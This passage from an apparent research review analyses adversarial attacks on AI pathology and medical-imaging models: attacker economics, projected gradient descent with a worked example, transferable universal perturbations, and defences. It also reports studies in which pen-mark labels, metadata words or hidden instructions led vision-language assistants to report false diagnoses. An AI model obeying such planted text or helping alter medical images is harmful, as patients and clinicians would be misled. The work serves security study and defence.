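where q is the chance that it achieves the goal, G is the gain, c is the cost of trying, d is the chance of detection and L is what the attacker then loses. Anyone who can alter an image file can usually also replace it, so a perturbation costs about as much as a swap plus the work of computing the pattern. To be the better choice, it has to succeed more often or lower d.

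In an invented example, a fraud is worth $100,000, detection costs the attacker $1 million, and using a perturbation instead of a simpler method costs an extra $20,000. If both methods are equally likely to succeed, the perturbation is the better choice when it cuts the chance of detection by more than 2 percentage points. If it is 30 points less likely to succeed, it has to cut that chance by more than 5 points. Real penalties for medical fraud can be very heavy, as the Florida dermatologist's 22 years in prison show. The choice may therefore depend more on the risk of detection than on programming effort, and sceptics who stress how hard perturbations are to make may be focusing on the wrong factor.

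The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on how a digital laboratory works. Nobody has measured them.

| Route | Skill | Access | Cost | Risk of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted perturbation | High, but falling | Write access to the image, and the model or a similar one | Moderate | Low on casual viewing, higher if someone rescans the glass |
| Swapping a slide or image | Low | The glass, its label or the image file | Low | Moderate, because the tissue may not fit the case |
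| Selecting a favourable region or section | Knowledge of pathology | Ordinary laboratory work | Low | Very low |
| Editing the report | Low | The laboratory information system, or authority to sign | Low | Moderate, because the slide contradicts the report |
| Locking the system | Moderate | The hospital network | Moderate | Certain to be noticed, though the culprit may escape |

An attacker who wants payment for a false cancer diagnosis would most obviously falsify the report, since that is what supports the claim today. But the slide stays in storage, and anyone who looks at it again may see benign tissue. Swapping in another patient's tumour solves that problem because the slide then matches the report. Perturbing the image doesn't, because a second pathologist would still see benign tissue on the slide. A perturbation becomes useful only if the insurer runs or checks the AI, and even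 then, choosing a different section of tissue might be enough in a borderline case. That wouldn't work on tissue with no cancer, so a clinic that wanted to bill for clearly healthy patients would need a cruder method.

Perturbations have the most to offer a sponsor who wants a better trial result. Finlayson and colleagues noted in the 2018 preprint that a company could perturb its images and still release them for public inspection. A sponsor needs the result to survive years of scrutiny, so editing a score or substituting another patient's biopsy is risky. But blinding hinders every method that changes individual patients' results, and a suspicious regulator could ask for the glass slides to be scanned again. Sponsors also have options that don't involve tampering. WAYFIND's result depended on the scoring method, so unless the method is fixed in advance, a company could choose one after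 seeing the results instead of altering images.

An adversarial perturbation is the least useful method for an attacker who wants to disrupt a laboratory. Ransomware can stop scanning and reporting at the same time, and the attacker can demand money to restore them. If an attacker corrupted only the AI's results, the laboratory could switch the software off and read the slides without it, as most laboratories already do.

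### When the simpler routes might fail

In the mole scenario, identity checks forced the fraudsters to give up swapping, though such checks are harder in pathology. In the 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues also proposed a defence that would catch both swapped files and perturbations. The scanner could store a hash, a short code computed from the image file, as soon as it makes the image. Any later change, however small, would produce a different code. Hashing would not catch someone who selected a convenient piece of tissue before scanning, so a laboratory that adopted it would push cheats towards selection and away from perturbations.

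Simple alterations may also fail to fool the software. As a control, Finlayson's team pasted pieces of real images into their test images, taking them from the image that the model had most confidently assigned to the desired diagnosis. The three classifiers still got between 67.5% and 92.1% of cases right. When the team instead pasted in patches computed on a separate copy of the model, accuracy fell below 10%. However, the experiment didn't test replacing the whole image, which is what a slide swap does.

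Crude tricks that fool a detector can also make people suspicious. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), participants recognised 51% of ordinary phishing pages and 62% of pages that phishers had altered to evade detectors. When the alteration was a typing error, they recognised 85%. An attacker who has to get an image past both a model and a pathologist might go to more trouble to make a change that people can't see.

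Perturbation attacks also take less skill than they used to. Finlayson's team published its code in 2018. Dreadnode, which makes security-testing tools, now documents ready-made attacks on image classifiers, including some that need only the model's final answer. AI agents can write and run much of the remaining code. This lowers c for perturbations, but agents also make it easier to break into networks and forge documents, so perturbations don't necessarily become more attractive relative to the alternatives. Attack software also doesn't provide write access to a hospital's images.

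It is also unclear how far evidence from spam and phishing applies to hospitals. A spammer can send millions of messages, lose nearly all of them and learn from the few that arrive. A dishonest laboratory has a limited number of patients and could lose its licence, so it might work harder for each success. It also controls the image, whereas a spammer has to guess from outside how a filter works. That control makes it easier to add perturbations, but also to swap images or select favourable ones. The security cases are a reason to expect simple methods first, but they are weaker evidence of what a careful insider would do once those methods stopped working.

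Raff and colleagues accept that adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest route for attackers if organisations improve only their conventional security and the accuracy of their models, but they give no date. Hospitals that still lose whole networks to ransomware are probably some way from that point.

### Whether selecting a slide is an attack

Part of the disagreement is about what "adversarial" means. Finlayson's view that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it comes from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018). They criticised dozens of papers on defences for assuming a peculiar attacker, who receives a random image and may change it only slightly.

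Real attackers can often make changes that people would notice. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture to evade a copyright filter. A spammer can compose an image from scratch. Gilmer and his co-authors looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make a change that no human could detect, and found no compelling example. An attacker could knock over a stop sign instead of adding the subtle marks that researchers often warned might fool a self-driving car.

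Their example of a speed camera is closer to pathology. A driver might alter a number plate so that the software misreads it, but the misreading could send the photograph to a human reviewer. Something like fake mud would work better because it defeats the reviewer too. By the same logic, someone who wants to deceive a pathologist and an assistive product should prefer to swap the slide, which can mislead both. This argument is weaker for a TROP2 score or a ten-year risk estimate, which no pathologist can check by eye.

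Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model makes a mistake. In the study of Galen Second Read, the product raised cancer alerts on more than a third of benign prostate cases, so someone who wanted a false alert would often have got one without altering the slide. The product is meant to be cautious, and an alert is not a diagnosis, but an insurer that paid on such alerts would have much more to fear from these ordinary errors than from perturbations.

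Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in part. He argued that the number of mistakes a model makes usually matters less for security than how easily attackers can find and repeat them. A computed perturbation produces an error almost whenever an attacker wants one. A laboratory that needs a false result for one patient can't rely on chance errors, and may run out of tissue before it finds a section that the model misreads.

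The technology writer Tom Slee objects to the broad definition on different grounds in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (2019), a reply to the *Science* article. Slee contrasts attacks with workarounds, which are inputs crafted to make a model correct a mistake. The two are opposites in an experiment, where the researcher knows the right answer, but nobody can tell them apart in a clinic when the right answer is uncertain, as it often is. An oncologist who has a second piece of tumour tested may be gaming a threshold or correcting for a bad measurement. Slee adds that counting any attempt to influence a model as an attack would make writing an appealing CV an attack too.

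He also thought the *Science* article mostly took the insurer's side. He argued that storing hashes to prevent tampering would also stop doctors from working around bad decisions, leaving them less able to resist an insurer that wanted to pay less. This is a fair criticism of controls on billing codes and clinical notes, where small changes of wording can be honest. It is less persuasive for slide images, since a doctor who thinks the software is wrong can say so without secretly altering the image.

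Dentistry already provides an example of the ambiguity. In Dentistry33's interview *Insurance companies exploiting AI*, a dentist named Ricci says that insurers began using AI in June 2021, and advises colleagues to send images of fractured teeth with their claims. Ricci says these images often cause the insurer's system to pass the claim to a human, which improves the odds of approval. This may be an attack under the broad definition, because the dentist chooses images for their effect on a model. Slee would probably consider it a workaround, and its immediate aim is only to get a person to look at the claim. It also fits the sceptics' prediction, because the dentist only has to attach another picture. We can't tell from one interview how many dentists do this, or whether anyone has tried something subtler.

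The attack rate λ could be many times higher, and much harder to measure, if it includes deliberately selecting favourable images as well as computing perturbations. A perturbation leaves altered pixels that someone could find, but a technician who cuts a second section because the first one folded leaves the same record as one who cuts it to get a more favourable score. An auditor might still see a pattern across many cases, such as one laboratory rescanning slides far more often when the first score fell just short of a payment threshold. That would give a rough idea of how common selection was, but would not prove intent in any single case.

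## What access an attacker needs, and what experiments show at each level

A technician can pick a convenient section of tissue with no more access than their job already gives them. An attacker who uses a computed perturbation usually needs some knowledge of a model and always needs a way to change the target's input. Research papers describe the knowledge in detail but mostly assume the attacker can change the input. In the experiments with pixel patterns, the researchers added the pattern to images they already had.

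### What the attacker has to change

The most direct route is to edit the image file after the scanner has made it. Wang and colleagues list places where this could happen, including the scanner, cloud storage, the image archive, the connections between them, and the web portals where people upload slides for a second opinion. An outsider would have to break into one of these systems, but many of those with a financial motive, such as the laboratory that scans the slides or a contractor who uploads images for a drug trial, already have write access.

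An attacker could also alter the glass before it is scanned. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone in the supply chain could use nanoscale fabrication to build the pattern into slides or coverslips, so that the scanner would record it together with the tissue. They describe this as a possibility and do not report an experiment. The attacker would not need access to the hospital's network, but would need precision manufacturing and a way to get the altered glass to the right laboratory.

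A third target is the model itself. Geller (2026) reports a warning from the security firm Eclypsium that someone who controls the firmware or system software of the computer running a model can alter its behaviour (*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). The warning is about AI in general, not pathology. An attacker with that much control over a pathology server could change the scores directly and would have no reason to compute a perturbation.

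### How an attacker computes a perturbation

The step-by-step method outlined earlier is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker chooses a loss L, a number that rises as the model moves away from the right answer, and repeats this step:

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α × sign(gₜ), −ε, ε).

Here δₜ is the change to one pixel value after t steps, and α is the step size. The gradient gₜ is the rate at which L rises when that pixel value rises, and the formula uses only its sign. "Clip" cuts any total change larger than ε back to ε, which is why the method is called "projected".

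Suppose a pixel value is 0.600, the budget ε is 0.010, the step α is 0.004 and the gradient is +2.1. The attacker raises the value by 0.004 and recalculates the gradient. It is now +0.9, so the attacker raises the value by 0.004 again, to 0.608. The next gradient is +0.2. Another full step would bring the total change to 0.012, so the attacker clips it to 0.010 and the pixel value ends at 0.610. In an 8-bit image, the value moves from grey level 153 to 156 out of 255. The attacker does this for every pixel value at once, and recalculates all the gradients after each step because the model's response changes as the image changes.

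An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer changes the image to reduce the loss for that answer, instead of increasing the loss for the correct one. The two methods are practically the same if the model can give only two answers, because making "tumour" less likely also makes "no tumour" more likely.

### The exact image and the exact model

Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) ran what they believed was the first systematic test of adversarial attacks in pathology, reported in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*. They trained a small convolutional network to tell whether a patch of breast tissue contained tumour cells, and it was right 89% of the time. With full access to the network, they could flip its answer on every patch they attacked, even when they changed each pixel by no more than half a grey level, the smallest change that can alter a stored pixel value after rounding. The attacks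 also worked consistently when they changed only 20% of the pixels.

They then computed a universal perturbation from training patches that contained tumour. It made the network miss the tumour in 319 of 376 new patches (84.8%). So an attacker who knew the model could cause a chosen error on images they had never seen.

A pathologist labelled 20 of the tumour patches in two rounds, finding tumour in 17 and 18 of the original patches and in 18 of the perturbed ones both times. The perturbation therefore had little or no effect on the pathologist's diagnoses, but these results don't show whether the pathologist could see that the images had been altered.

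Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer, the newer design that most pathology foundation models now use. They trained both to distinguish three subtypes of kidney cancer on slides from 897 patients, then tested them on slides from 249 patients from Aachen. They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient with a given subtype above a random patient without it. A perfect model gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

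PGD cut the convolutional network's AUROC from 0.960 to 0.429, which is worse than guessing, using changes too small to see (ε = 0.0015, the largest of three such budgets). The transformer's AUROC fell from 0.958 to 0.827. On a harder task, telling two subtypes of stomach cancer apart, the convolutional network's AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.000, which means the attack had completely reversed its ranking of the cases.

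The team also tested how strong the noise must be before a person notices it. They perturbed three image tiles at 50 strengths each, from 0 to 0.5, and asked a medical doctor, who did not know which were which, whether any noise was visible. The threshold was an ε of 0.19 for noise computed on the convolutional network and 0.13 for noise computed on the transformer. One doctor and three tiles give only a rough estimate, and elsewhere the paper uses 0.1 as the threshold. By any of these figures, an attacker could use an ε many times larger than 0.0015 before a person saw the noise.

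Wang and colleagues measured how much it helps an attacker to have the patient's own image. When they computed a separate perturbation for each patch, the accuracy of a classifier built on the foundation model UNI2-h fell from 97.37% to zero on those patches. When they applied the same perturbations to other patches, accuracy stayed at 95%. They then assumed that the attacker knew only the type of tissue, and computed one perturbation per type. On new images of the matching tissue type, accuracy fell to 29.80%.

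Their universal perturbation required even less information about the image and was more effective on new images. They made it from 900 patches of colorectal tissue in about 13 minutes on a single graphics card. It cut accuracy on unseen patches to 12.27%, which is close to guessing among the classifier's nine tissue types. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The universal and type-specific patterns aren't fully comparable, because the team computed the universal one by disrupting the model's features and the others by attacking its final answer. Still, an attacker who knows the model doesn't seem to need the patient's slide in advance.

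### An open foundation model inside a product

Few attackers would have all the parameters of a commercial product, but they may have most of them if the developer built it on a public foundation model. Wang and colleagues downloaded all seven of their main test models from the website Hugging Face. In a product built on one of these models, only the last layers might be secret.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested this case on whole slides in *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*. They assumed that the attacker knows the feature extractor and the aggregation step but doesn't know what the product does with the result, such as finding tumours, grading them or predicting a mutation. The attacker therefore can't use a loss based on the right answer. They chose one patch at random from each slide, about a thousandth of the total, and changed its pixel values by at most 4 grey levels, or 0.016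 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes were chosen to move the slide's summary z as far as possible from its original value, measured by the average squared difference.

In the worst cases, this cut the foundation model TITAN's accuracy at finding tumour in lymph nodes from 98.3% to 41.8%, and PRISM's accuracy at distinguishing 12 kinds of brain tumour from 89.9% to 28.3%. A third model, CHIEF, lost less than 5 percentage points on most tasks but fell from 84.3% to 51.3% on the lymph nodes. The paper's abstract gives the worst loss as 20%, but its results show much larger losses, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

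One patch in a thousand can matter this much because the model combines patches in a weighted sum, where a patch whose features resemble something important can get a large weight. An attacker who knows the aggregation step can alter a patch so that it gets one. Liu and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often on healthy slides than on slides with tumour. They attribute this to how such models learn, since a single tumour patch can make a whole slide positive. By the same logic, someone who wants to hide a tumour has to overcome all the other patches that show it. A clinic that wanted a false cancer finding might therefore have an easier task than someone who wanted a cancer missed.

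Altering more patches increased the damage faster than altering one patch more strongly, though both increased it. The team raised the number of altered patches from one to eight and, separately, raised the limit on changes to a single patch from 4 grey levels to 64. An attacker can therefore keep the changes well below what people can see and spread them over a little more tissue.

Wang and colleagues' own test on whole slides had a milder result. They attacked SlideChat, a research assistant that answers questions about slides. They computed a universal perturbation on CONCH, the model SlideChat uses to read patches, and added it to the patches of each slide. Accuracy at predicting whether a breast cancer carries the oestrogen receptor fell from 79.3% to 60.6%, but overall accuracy across the slide-level tasks fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. The team takes this as compelling evidence that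 aggregation doesn't cancel the damage. That seems right, but the overall loss of five points is much smaller than the collapse they saw on single patches.

SlideChat also lost much less accuracy than TITAN and PRISM did when Liu and colleagues altered one patch per slide. This is probably because Liu and colleagues knew how the models combined their patches and computed a new perturbation for every slide, while the pattern used on SlideChat was fixed and designed without regard to the later stages. SlideChat also had less accuracy to lose, since it was wrong nearly half the time before the attack.

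Neither attack was designed to produce a particular wrong answer. Work on ordinary photographs suggests that an attacker may be able to do this knowing only the part of a system that turns images into features. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack on vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Using only the feature-extracting part, the researchers made a model describe a military tank as an ambulance. The same method could in principle pull the features of a benign patch towards those of a tumour. The experiment does not show whether the error would survive when a system combines that patch with thousands of unaltered ones.

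### Only the model's answers

An attacker without the model's parameters can try changes to an image and observe how the model's output responds. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested one such method, the Square attack, which adds square-shaped changes at random positions. At an ε of 0.0015, it changed the convolutional network's answer on 24% of tiles and the transformer's on 3%. PGD, which uses the parameters, changed 50% and 14%. At an ε of 0.1, the Square attack changed more than half of both networks' answers.

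*One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) instead changed a single pixel by any amount. The researchers attacked an IBM breast cancer detector with differential evolution, a search that generates many candidate changes, keeps the best ones and recombines them. The search needs the model's scores but not its gradients. In some cases, changing one pixel reversed the detector's result. This attack has a very large ε, as defined earlier, but one odd pixel on a slide is hard for a person to spot, so ε alone is a poor measure of how visible an attack is.

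These methods would be slow on a real slide. The Square attack took about 30 seconds per tile. A slide of the size described earlier would make about 18,000 tiles of the size used in the 2022 study, so attacking them all in sequence would take about six days. An attacker could skip the background and concentrate on a few tiles. But a product that gives only a label or one score for the whole slide reveals much less about the effect of each change than the researchers' models did. The attacker would also have to run the altered slide through the product repeatedly, which is easier for a laboratory that owns the software than for an intruder trying to avoid notice.

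### No knowledge of the model

The attacker's remaining option is to compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers to the target. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) called this the most realistic scenario for medical imaging and tested it on eye images, radiology and pathology. The attacks were considerably weaker when the two models were trained on different data, and a difference in architecture weakened them further. A company that trains its own network on its own slides would therefore have some protection against attackers who don't know its data or architecture.

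Wang and colleagues' results are worse news for such a company. They computed the pattern on UNI2-h, and it reduced the accuracy of the foundation model Virchow2 from 97.23% to 25.52%, as described earlier. The same pattern worked on two convolutional networks, although UNI2-h is a transformer. KimiaNet's accuracy fell from 92.75% to 46.89% on images of lung and colon tissue, and CSCO's fell from 83.14% to 20.01%.

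The team designed the perturbation to work on models other than UNI2-h. While calculating it, they repeatedly hid random parts of the pattern and ignored some of the model's internal connections, so that the pattern couldn't depend on quirks of one model. Without these measures it did more damage to UNI2-h and less to the others. The result was a scatter of dark specks that look rather like cell nuclei. The team's explanation is that every good pathology model has to rely on nuclei, so false ones disrupt all of them. If this is right, training on private data would not protect a company's model much, because the model would still have to rely on nuclei.

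The same pattern harms some models much less than others, however. It left the foundation model Prov-GigaPath with 48.69% accuracy, almost twice as much as it left Virchow2, and accuracy with CONCH fell only from 95.6% to 78.9%. An attacker who doesn't know what is inside a product can't tell in advance which of these results to expect. That may not matter to a saboteur who would accept any damage, but a fraudster who needs to change one particular patient's result could not rely on the attack.

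*When Background Matters* (2026) also reports transferable attacks on medical vision-language models. The attacks worked best when the attacker altered both the text and the image, and altering the image alone brought only moderate gains. An attacker would be limited to the weaker version against a product that takes only images as input.

An attacker can fool some vision-language models by adding a written label to the slide image, without calculating anything or using a second model. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues tested three general-purpose models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The journal NEJM AI published the work in 2025, according to EKFZ for Digital Health, a research centre in Dresden. The team added handwritten-looking labels to slide images, giving the tumour stage, the number of lymph nodes with cancer or the mutation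 type. When the label was false, all three models got every case wrong because they relied on the label instead of the tissue. When it was true, two models got every case right and the third got 84% right. Without labels, average accuracy ranged from 31% to 64% depending on the task.

The team put the logo of an invented prostate cancer centre on slides of ovarian cancer, and the logo of an invented ovarian cancer centre on slides of prostate cancer. The models' accuracy at naming the organ fell to between 0% and 9%, and telling them to look only at the tissue made no significant difference.

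Here the attacker does choose the wrong answer, by writing it on the slide, and needs only a pen. Pen marks are common enough that a new one wouldn't look strange. Five German institutions checked samples of their own cases and found marks on 18.1% of slides, and two-thirds of the marked slides carried readable text. But this is a weakness of models that can read text, and the three models were not medical devices. A specialised model that cuts tissue into patches and discards the empty glass would usually not process a note in the margin. A mark over the tissue might cause errors in such a model, but it wouldn't work as an instruction.

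*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* describes related experiments that tried to manipulate, through explicit deception, what such models reported about images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. Three of the images showed stained tissue. Clusmann and colleagues, who had worked on the earlier experiments, write that hidden instructions could make a model that had correctly diagnosed a tumour report a healthy scan instead.

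More recent models are still vulnerable. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in April 2026 on 52 close-up photographs of moles and melanomas. They put one false word, "benign" or "malign", in a corner of the image or in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the picture. Accuracy fell from about 60% to between 0% and 2%, while the models' confidence stayed the same. The false word worked just as well in the metadata, where a doctor looking at the picture would not see it. The study did not test slides, but slide files also carry metadata, so a laboratory that let a general-purpose assistant read them could be open to the same attack.

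### Why transformers looked safe in 2022

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that pathology products should use transformers because these offered "inherent protection" against attacks. Four years later, Wang and colleagues made seven transformers fail with a single pattern. These results need not conflict, because the teams allowed very different amounts of change to the images.

The papers use different scales. Wang and colleagues keep their altered pixel values between 0 and 255, so their ε of 20 is 20/255, or about 0.078. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues don't state their scale, but their doctor saw noise at 0.19. That would be less than a fifth of one grey level if pixel values ran to 255, so the values must run from 0 to 1. Their main results stop at an ε of 0.0015. The later study, by Wang and colleagues, therefore uses an ε about 52 times larger.

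| Largest change (ε) | In grey levels out of 255 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 0.4 | Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues: AUROC falls to 0.429 for the convolutional network and 0.827 for the transformer |
| 0.002 | 0.5 | Foote and colleagues: every attacked patch gets the wrong answer |
| 0.016 | 4 | Liu and colleagues: one altered patch per slide cuts TITAN's accuracy on lymph nodes to 41.8% |
| 0.078 | 20 | Wang and colleagues: one fixed pattern cuts UNI2-h's accuracy to 12.27% |
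| 0.1 | 26 | Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues: PGD changes 64% of the convolutional network's answers and 61% of the transformer's |
| 0.13 to 0.19 | 33 to 48 | One doctor begins to see noise |

The 2022 paper had already reported that the transformer was hardly safer than the convolutional network at an ε of 0.1. The team considered this result of little practical importance because people might see such noise, but their own observer did not see the transformer's noise until ε reached 0.13. Wang and colleagues used a budget below both values and found that the damage to every model grew steadily with ε, as one would expect if transformers resist small changes but not larger ones.

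The experiments also differ in other ways. The 2022 attacks targeted a model trained for one task, while the 2026 pattern targeted the features of much larger models. One team measured AUROC for whole patients, and the other measured accuracy on single patches. The budget is probably the main reason for the different results, but confirming that would require running both attacks at the same ε on the same model.

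The larger budget is also more realistic because ordinary image files store only whole grey levels, a point neither paper discusses. A change of 0.0015 is about 0.4 of a level, so if an attacker added it to an 8-bit image and saved the result as 8-bit, rounding would remove it. The smallest change that would reliably survive is one level, or about 0.004, which is still far too faint to see. Anyone attacking a stored slide would therefore start above the range in which the transformer looked robust, so the 2022 advice is a weak reason to trust a product just because it uses a transformer.

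Even within the small budgets, the transformer was still vulnerable to an attack called AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from the image instead of adding noise. AdvDrop changed the transformer's answer on between 45% and 62% of tiles.

Defences also work less well against larger perturbations. One common defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on perturbed images so that it learns to ignore the perturbations. In the 2022 study, this raised the convolutional network's AUROC under the strongest of the three faint attacks from 0.429 to 0.932. At an ε of 0.1, however, PGD still changed 72% of that network's answers. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (2025) reports that a version designed for pathology reduces the damage at budgets of 4 and 8 grey levels, including damage from perturbations made on other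 models. The larger of those budgets is still less than half of what Wang and colleagues used.

Simpler defences have worked well only against attackers who don't expect them. Liu and colleagues added random noise of one grey level to every patch, which largely undid their own attack. Wang and colleagues blurred the images, which restored much of the accuracy but removed detail that a pathologist needs. When they computed a new pattern that accounted for the blurring, the attack worked again. A third defence, which adds extra trained inputs to each model, barely helped UNI2-h and lowered Prov-GigaPath's accuracy under attack from 48.7% to 9.96%.

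### From test patches to a product in use

All the experiments here attacked research models, not regulated products, so they don't establish Wang and colleagues' claim that even "potentially FDA-regulated" systems can be compromised by someone with no access to the model. Virchow2 comes from Paige, the company behind Paige Prostate, but the FDA authorised Paige Prostate in 2021, before Virchow existed, so a successful attack on one is little evidence that the other is vulnerable.

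A pattern that works on patches might fail on a product. Wang and colleagues added a pattern of 224 by 224 pixels to patches of exactly that size, and they note that it lines up with the small tiles into which a transformer divides each patch. An attacker who edits a file in the archive has to guess where the product will cut its patches. If the guess is wrong, each patch will contain misaligned pieces of several copies of the pattern. The researchers made their pattern for images at half a micrometre per pixel. If a laboratory scans at a quarter of a micrometre and the software shrinks the image before reading it, the shrinking will blur a pattern drawn at full resolution, and blurring weakened the original attack. Many slide files also use lossy compression, which discards some fine detail.

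An attacker who knew about these steps could probably account for them when calculating the pattern, as Wang and colleagues did with their filter. But this requires knowledge of the product that a black-box attacker is assumed to lack. I expect a first attempt against an unfamiliar product to do much less damage than the published figures for patches suggest. A laboratory insider who can run the software and adjust the pattern would probably do better than that first attempt.

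If a model can give only two answers, an attacker can get a chosen false diagnosis by reversing the correct one. The one-pixel attack did this to IBM's detector in some cases without using its gradients, though the search has to query the model many times. No experiment described here used pixel changes to steer a specialised pathology model towards one particular wrong answer among several without access to its parameters. Wang and colleagues did not need the parameters but could not control which error the model made. In the pen-mark study, the error was chosen in advance, but the models attacked were general-purpose ones that read text.

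This gap matters most to a drug-trial sponsor, who needs a lower fibrosis score and could be harmed by an arbitrary wrong one. It matters less to a clinic that only needs "malignant" instead of "benign". With only two possible answers, a pattern that just scrambles the features might still push most slides towards the same one, and an attacker could test the pattern to find out which.

The gap may not last, since directed attacks that need only the image-reading part of a system already exist for ordinary photographs. The makers of a regulated product are best placed to test it, because they have the parameters, the slides and the whole chain from scanner to report. They may already have done so privately, since a manufacturer that found a serious weakness would have little reason to publish it.

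## Would the pathologist or the laboratory notice?

An attack that gets through the whole chain from scanner to software can still fail if someone notices that the software's answer is wrong. A pathologist who overrules a false cancer alert, for example, keeps the patient from harm. But the pathologist may blame the software and move on to the next case, and the event will be recorded as an attack only if somebody works out that a person caused the wrong answer.

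### When the software contradicts the pathologist

Wang and colleagues argue that a faint perturbation deceives only the software. They say the pathologist's own reading of the tissue "remains unhindered", so a disagreement between the pathologist and the software would expose the problem. This assumes that pathologists stick to their own reading, but people often accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

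*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing an AI's estimate affects pathologists' own estimates. In the study, 28 people, 25 of them pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. After a two-week break, the same people estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real model that did very well on about half of the images and made sizeable errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because 25% is the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

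In 38 of the 560 estimates with AI (7%), someone who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side of the threshold. In another 29, the AI corrected a mistake. The average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12, so the AI helped overall. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the 7% figure from the same 28 people, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

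The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. To find how often pathologists fall for a wrong answer, we would count only the estimates where the AI was wrong. If it had been on the wrong side of the threshold a quarter of the time, for example, the same 38 cases would be 27% of those estimates. This rate is the relevant one for an attack, because a successful attack makes the software wrong every time. On the other hand, there was no second round without AI for comparison. Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since people can give different answers when they estimate something by eye twice.

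On average, participants moved part of the way towards the AI's number. When the AI was further from the truth than they were, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.64 in a statistical model of their final answers and the AI's had a weight of 0.30, plus a constant of 2.2 points. A pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 50% would end up at about 30%, on the other side of the threshold. So a fraudster may be able to shift a borderline score even if the pathologist only partly trusts the software. A ten-second countdown did not make participants switch to the wrong side more often, but the estimates of those who switched were further from the truth (28 points, against 19 without the countdown).

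Experiments that count only the cases with wrong advice have found larger effects. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, a 2020 study of liver cancer, pathologists working alone were right on 76% of the difficult cases. With the software, they were right on 31% of those where it gave a wrong answer. On easier cases the figures were 92% and 65%. Part of this gap may be because slides that a model misclassifies are often hard for people too, but an attacker could make the model fail on a slide that people find easy.

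The closest imitation of an attack comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues planted the errors. They told 27 radiologists that a new AI product was suggesting how suspicious each mammogram looked. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. An attacker who left a product alone until the staff trusted it might get a similar effect. However, the radiologists chose between categories of suspicion, and neighbouring categories are easier to confuse than cancer and healthy tissue.

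Pathologists resisted wrong advice better when deciding whether a slide contained cancer at all. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists read 115 throat biopsies with and without AI. With AI, they read slides of invasive cancer 312 times and missed it 35 times. The software had also missed the cancer in 19 of those 35 readings, but the same pathologist had found it when working alone in only five of the 19. The software also mistook three precancerous lesions for cancer, and the pathologists corrected all three. This is a small sample, but it suggests that a clinic would struggle to get a false cancer diagnosis past an honest pathologist by fooling the software alone.

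The software had marked its answers on the missed cancers as low-confidence, but the less experienced pathologists followed them. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up warning when confidence is low. The warning would help less against an attacker, because a perturbation can make a model give a wrong answer with very high confidence, as Finlayson's experiments showed.

Even when a pathologist overrules the software, nothing about the case shows whether an attack caused the error, because AI makes similar mistakes without one. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* describes three aggressive prostate cancers that a model missed although they were obvious to pathologists, which is the same error that an attack to hide a tumour would cause.

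A laboratory could still notice an unusual number of disagreements if it knew how many to expect. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, recommends running a new tool silently alongside normal work before anyone relies on it, and having a clear policy for when the pathologist and the software disagree. The laboratory could use the silent period to measure how often the two normally disagree. A saboteur who put a universal perturbation on every slide would probably push that rate well above normal, but a single altered slide would not change it noticeably, especially with a product that raises as many false alerts as Galen Second Read.

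### Recognising a forged image

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues also expected experts to easily catch attacks that add faint noise, because the software's answer would not match the image. They therefore tested a different attack on mammograms, one that visibly changes the tissue in the image to match the wrong answer.

Researchers trained a model to detect breast cancer using images from 1,284 women. They then trained generative networks to add cancerous tissue to normal images and remove it from others. The altered versions fooled the model for 251 (69.1%) of the 363 test images it had originally classified correctly. Removing cancerous tissue fooled the model 95.5% of the time, and adding it did so 65.5% of the time.

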